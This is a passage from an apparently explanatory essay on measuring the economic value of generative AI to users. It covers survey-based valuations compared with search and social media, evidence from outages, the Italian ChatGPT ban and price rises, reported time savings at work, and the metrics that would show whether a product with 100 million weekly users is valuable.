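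In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500, the highest offer, and the calculated average excludes any value they placed on the product above that amount. If they needed $1,000 on average, the overall average would be $60 higher. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and such people may accept small payments more readily than others.

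The payments in the AI surveys were also hypothetical, and people may agree to give up a product for less money when they don't actually have to give it up. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times higher when the money was real. Applying that ratio to AI would raise the March median to about $40 a month, though the ratio may be different for chatbots.

### Search, e-mail and social media

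Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, used the same method for older digital products. They asked about a year without each category in the table, so the monthly figures here are the yearly ones divided by 12. For Facebook alone, they asked about one month and made the choice real for one in every 200 respondents, paying them after checking that they had stayed off the site.

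| What people would give up | Date | Median payment needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| All search engines | 2017 | $1,461 |
| All e-mail | 2017 | $701 |
| All digital maps | 2017 | $304 |
| Facebook, with real payments | 2017 | $38 |
| All social media | 2017 | $27 |
| All generative AI tools | July 2025 | $3.39 |
| All generative AI tools | March 2026 | $11.48 |

Facebook seems to be worth more than all social media, which can't be true for any one person. The real payments probably explain much of the difference. Also, only Facebook users answered the Facebook question, while the other surveys covered internet users in general. A year without search is likely to be more than 12 times as bad as a month without it, so the table overstates the gap between the older categories and AI.

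Even so, the typical user valued AI in 2026 far less than the typical internet user valued search or e-mail in 2017. Many people can't do their jobs without search or e-mail, while people who lose access to a chatbot can usually go back to searching the web. The total value of AI nationally is large because a few users would need hundreds of dollars a month to give it up.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated in *The Digital Welfare of Nations* that ten popular digital goods provide more than $2.5 trillion a year in benefits across 13 countries. Collis puts the American share at $1.29 trillion, and the March 2026 estimate for generative AI is about 13% of that amount.

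All these estimates assume that other people keep using the product, so they can't detect a collective trap. The $55 that TikTok users wanted for quitting while others stayed is the same kind of estimate. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that the value of TikTok and Instagram was positive on the standard measure but negative after counting the harm to non-users. The AI total may therefore be too high for uses like homework, where part of the value is keeping up with others.

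### Outages, bans and price rises

Losing access to a product shows people what it is like to do without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study of call-centre staff who used an AI assistant. During outages, the staff still handled customers' chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, apparently because they had learned from it. The assistant had therefore been valuable, but losing it for a day slowed them down less than their old speed would suggest.

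The Turkish students show the opposite problem. They did worse without AI than students who had never had it. An outage would have made AI look essential to them, even though they did worse partly because using AI had kept them from building a skill. A fall in performance when access ends can therefore reflect dependence as well as value.

A larger test came in spring 2023, when an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that measured the effect using activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Over the short period studied, the quantity and quality of Italian users' work did not change significantly overall, and both improved among less experienced users. Programmers could use other AI tools or get round the block, and ChatGPT was then only a few months old. The result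 suggests that many early users did not yet depend on it for programming, but provides little evidence about the coding agents of 2026.

A price rise tests how much more a product is worth to subscribers than they already pay. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of these, 43.5% said they would stay on their plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would go to a rival, and 14.5% would give up AI assistants altogether. If a $20 plan rose to $25 and subscribers responded this way, the plan's revenue would fall by 46%.

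Fewer subscribers would probably leave than say they would, because saying so doesn't commit them to leaving and people often put off cancelling. A company could measure the actual loss by raising the price for a randomly chosen group of subscribers. That test still wouldn't measure the value of the free version, which many of those who left would switch to.

### Saved time and finished work

Even a correct measure of a product's value to its user may not reflect its value to an employer. In Suh and Oh's survey of Korean workers, those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. About half reported saving almost no time, and a small group reported saving more than 20%.

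The workers also compared their output with a baseline of 100 before they used AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so workers who saved more time did not tend to produce more. About 36% of users reported producing less than before, which Suh and Oh attribute partly to people still getting used to the tools.

They conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work. That is about a third of the 3.8% saving, if the two percentages refer to similar numbers of hours. The rest could have gone into shorter hours or other tasks. A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out higher output for users in general, because all of them could have produced 5% more regardless of how much time they saved. People's guesses about their own output also contain large errors, which push any correlation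 towards zero.

Time saved at work is valuable to workers even if they take it as leisure. Users who saved 10% of their time rated the change in their job satisfaction about 0.4 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than users with the same output who saved none. A 10% increase in output was associated with a rise of only 0.07 points. Workers may therefore want to keep an AI assistant even if their employer sees no extra work from it.

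There is some evidence of the same pattern at home. Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT increased the time American households spent on leisure websites but did not change the time they spent on productive tasks such as job searches and education, counting time in ChatGPT. Using an economic model, they calculate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. But they could not observe what households produced, and their central estimate that leisure browsing more than quadrupled seems too large to take literally. If productive browsing did not fall, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced time away from the computer or on other devices, which the data do not cover.

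### Four products with 100 million weekly users

Suppose four AI products each have 100 million weekly active users. You would need a different figure for each product to determine whether it is valuable.

| Product | Why the total is inconclusive | Figure that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Each user pays $20 a month | Many may still be trying it out | Share of a year-old cohort still paying |
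| Free, and people seek it out | Using it costs little, and free rivals exist | Real payment that users need to give it up for a month |
| Built into another app | People see it without asking | Share of a random group who restore it after the company removes it |
| Employers require it | People may log in only to comply | Finished work of random teams with and without it |

The first product's 100 million subscribers pay $20 a month, or $24 billion a year in total, so they expect at least that much value. If 70% of the people who subscribed a year ago still pay, most of that group have judged it worth $20 a month after a year of use. If only 10% still pay, the 100 million are mostly newcomers paying to find out whether it is worth the price. Even with high retention, the surplus would be unknown, since subscribers might be getting $21 of value a month or $200.

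The second product needs a direct measure of value. Its owner could ask 10,000 users whether they would stop using it for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen payment, then act on the answers of one in every 200, as in the Facebook study. If the average user needed $10 to give it up for a month, the product would be worth $12 billion a year to its users, and if the average were 50 cents, $600 million. Users should keep access to rival chatbots during the test so that it measures what this product adds.

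For the third product, the company could remove the feature for a random 1% of its 100 million users and show each of them once how to restore it. If 400,000 of those million people restored it, about 40 million of all users would want it enough to make a small effort. If 30,000 did, the figure would be about 3 million. Either figure would be a minimum estimate of how many users like the feature, since some who like it would not bother to restore it.

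The fourth product might cost employers $30 a month for each worker. If an hour of work costs the employer $40, the product has to produce 45 minutes of extra useful work a month to pay for itself. The Korean workers' average time saving would come to about six and a half hours a month, so employers would break even if workers put about 11% of the saved time into equally useful work. Employers could find out whether they did by examining the finished work of randomly chosen teams. If workers took all the saved time as leisure, the product might still be worthwhile for the employer if the extra leisure made them less likely to quit.
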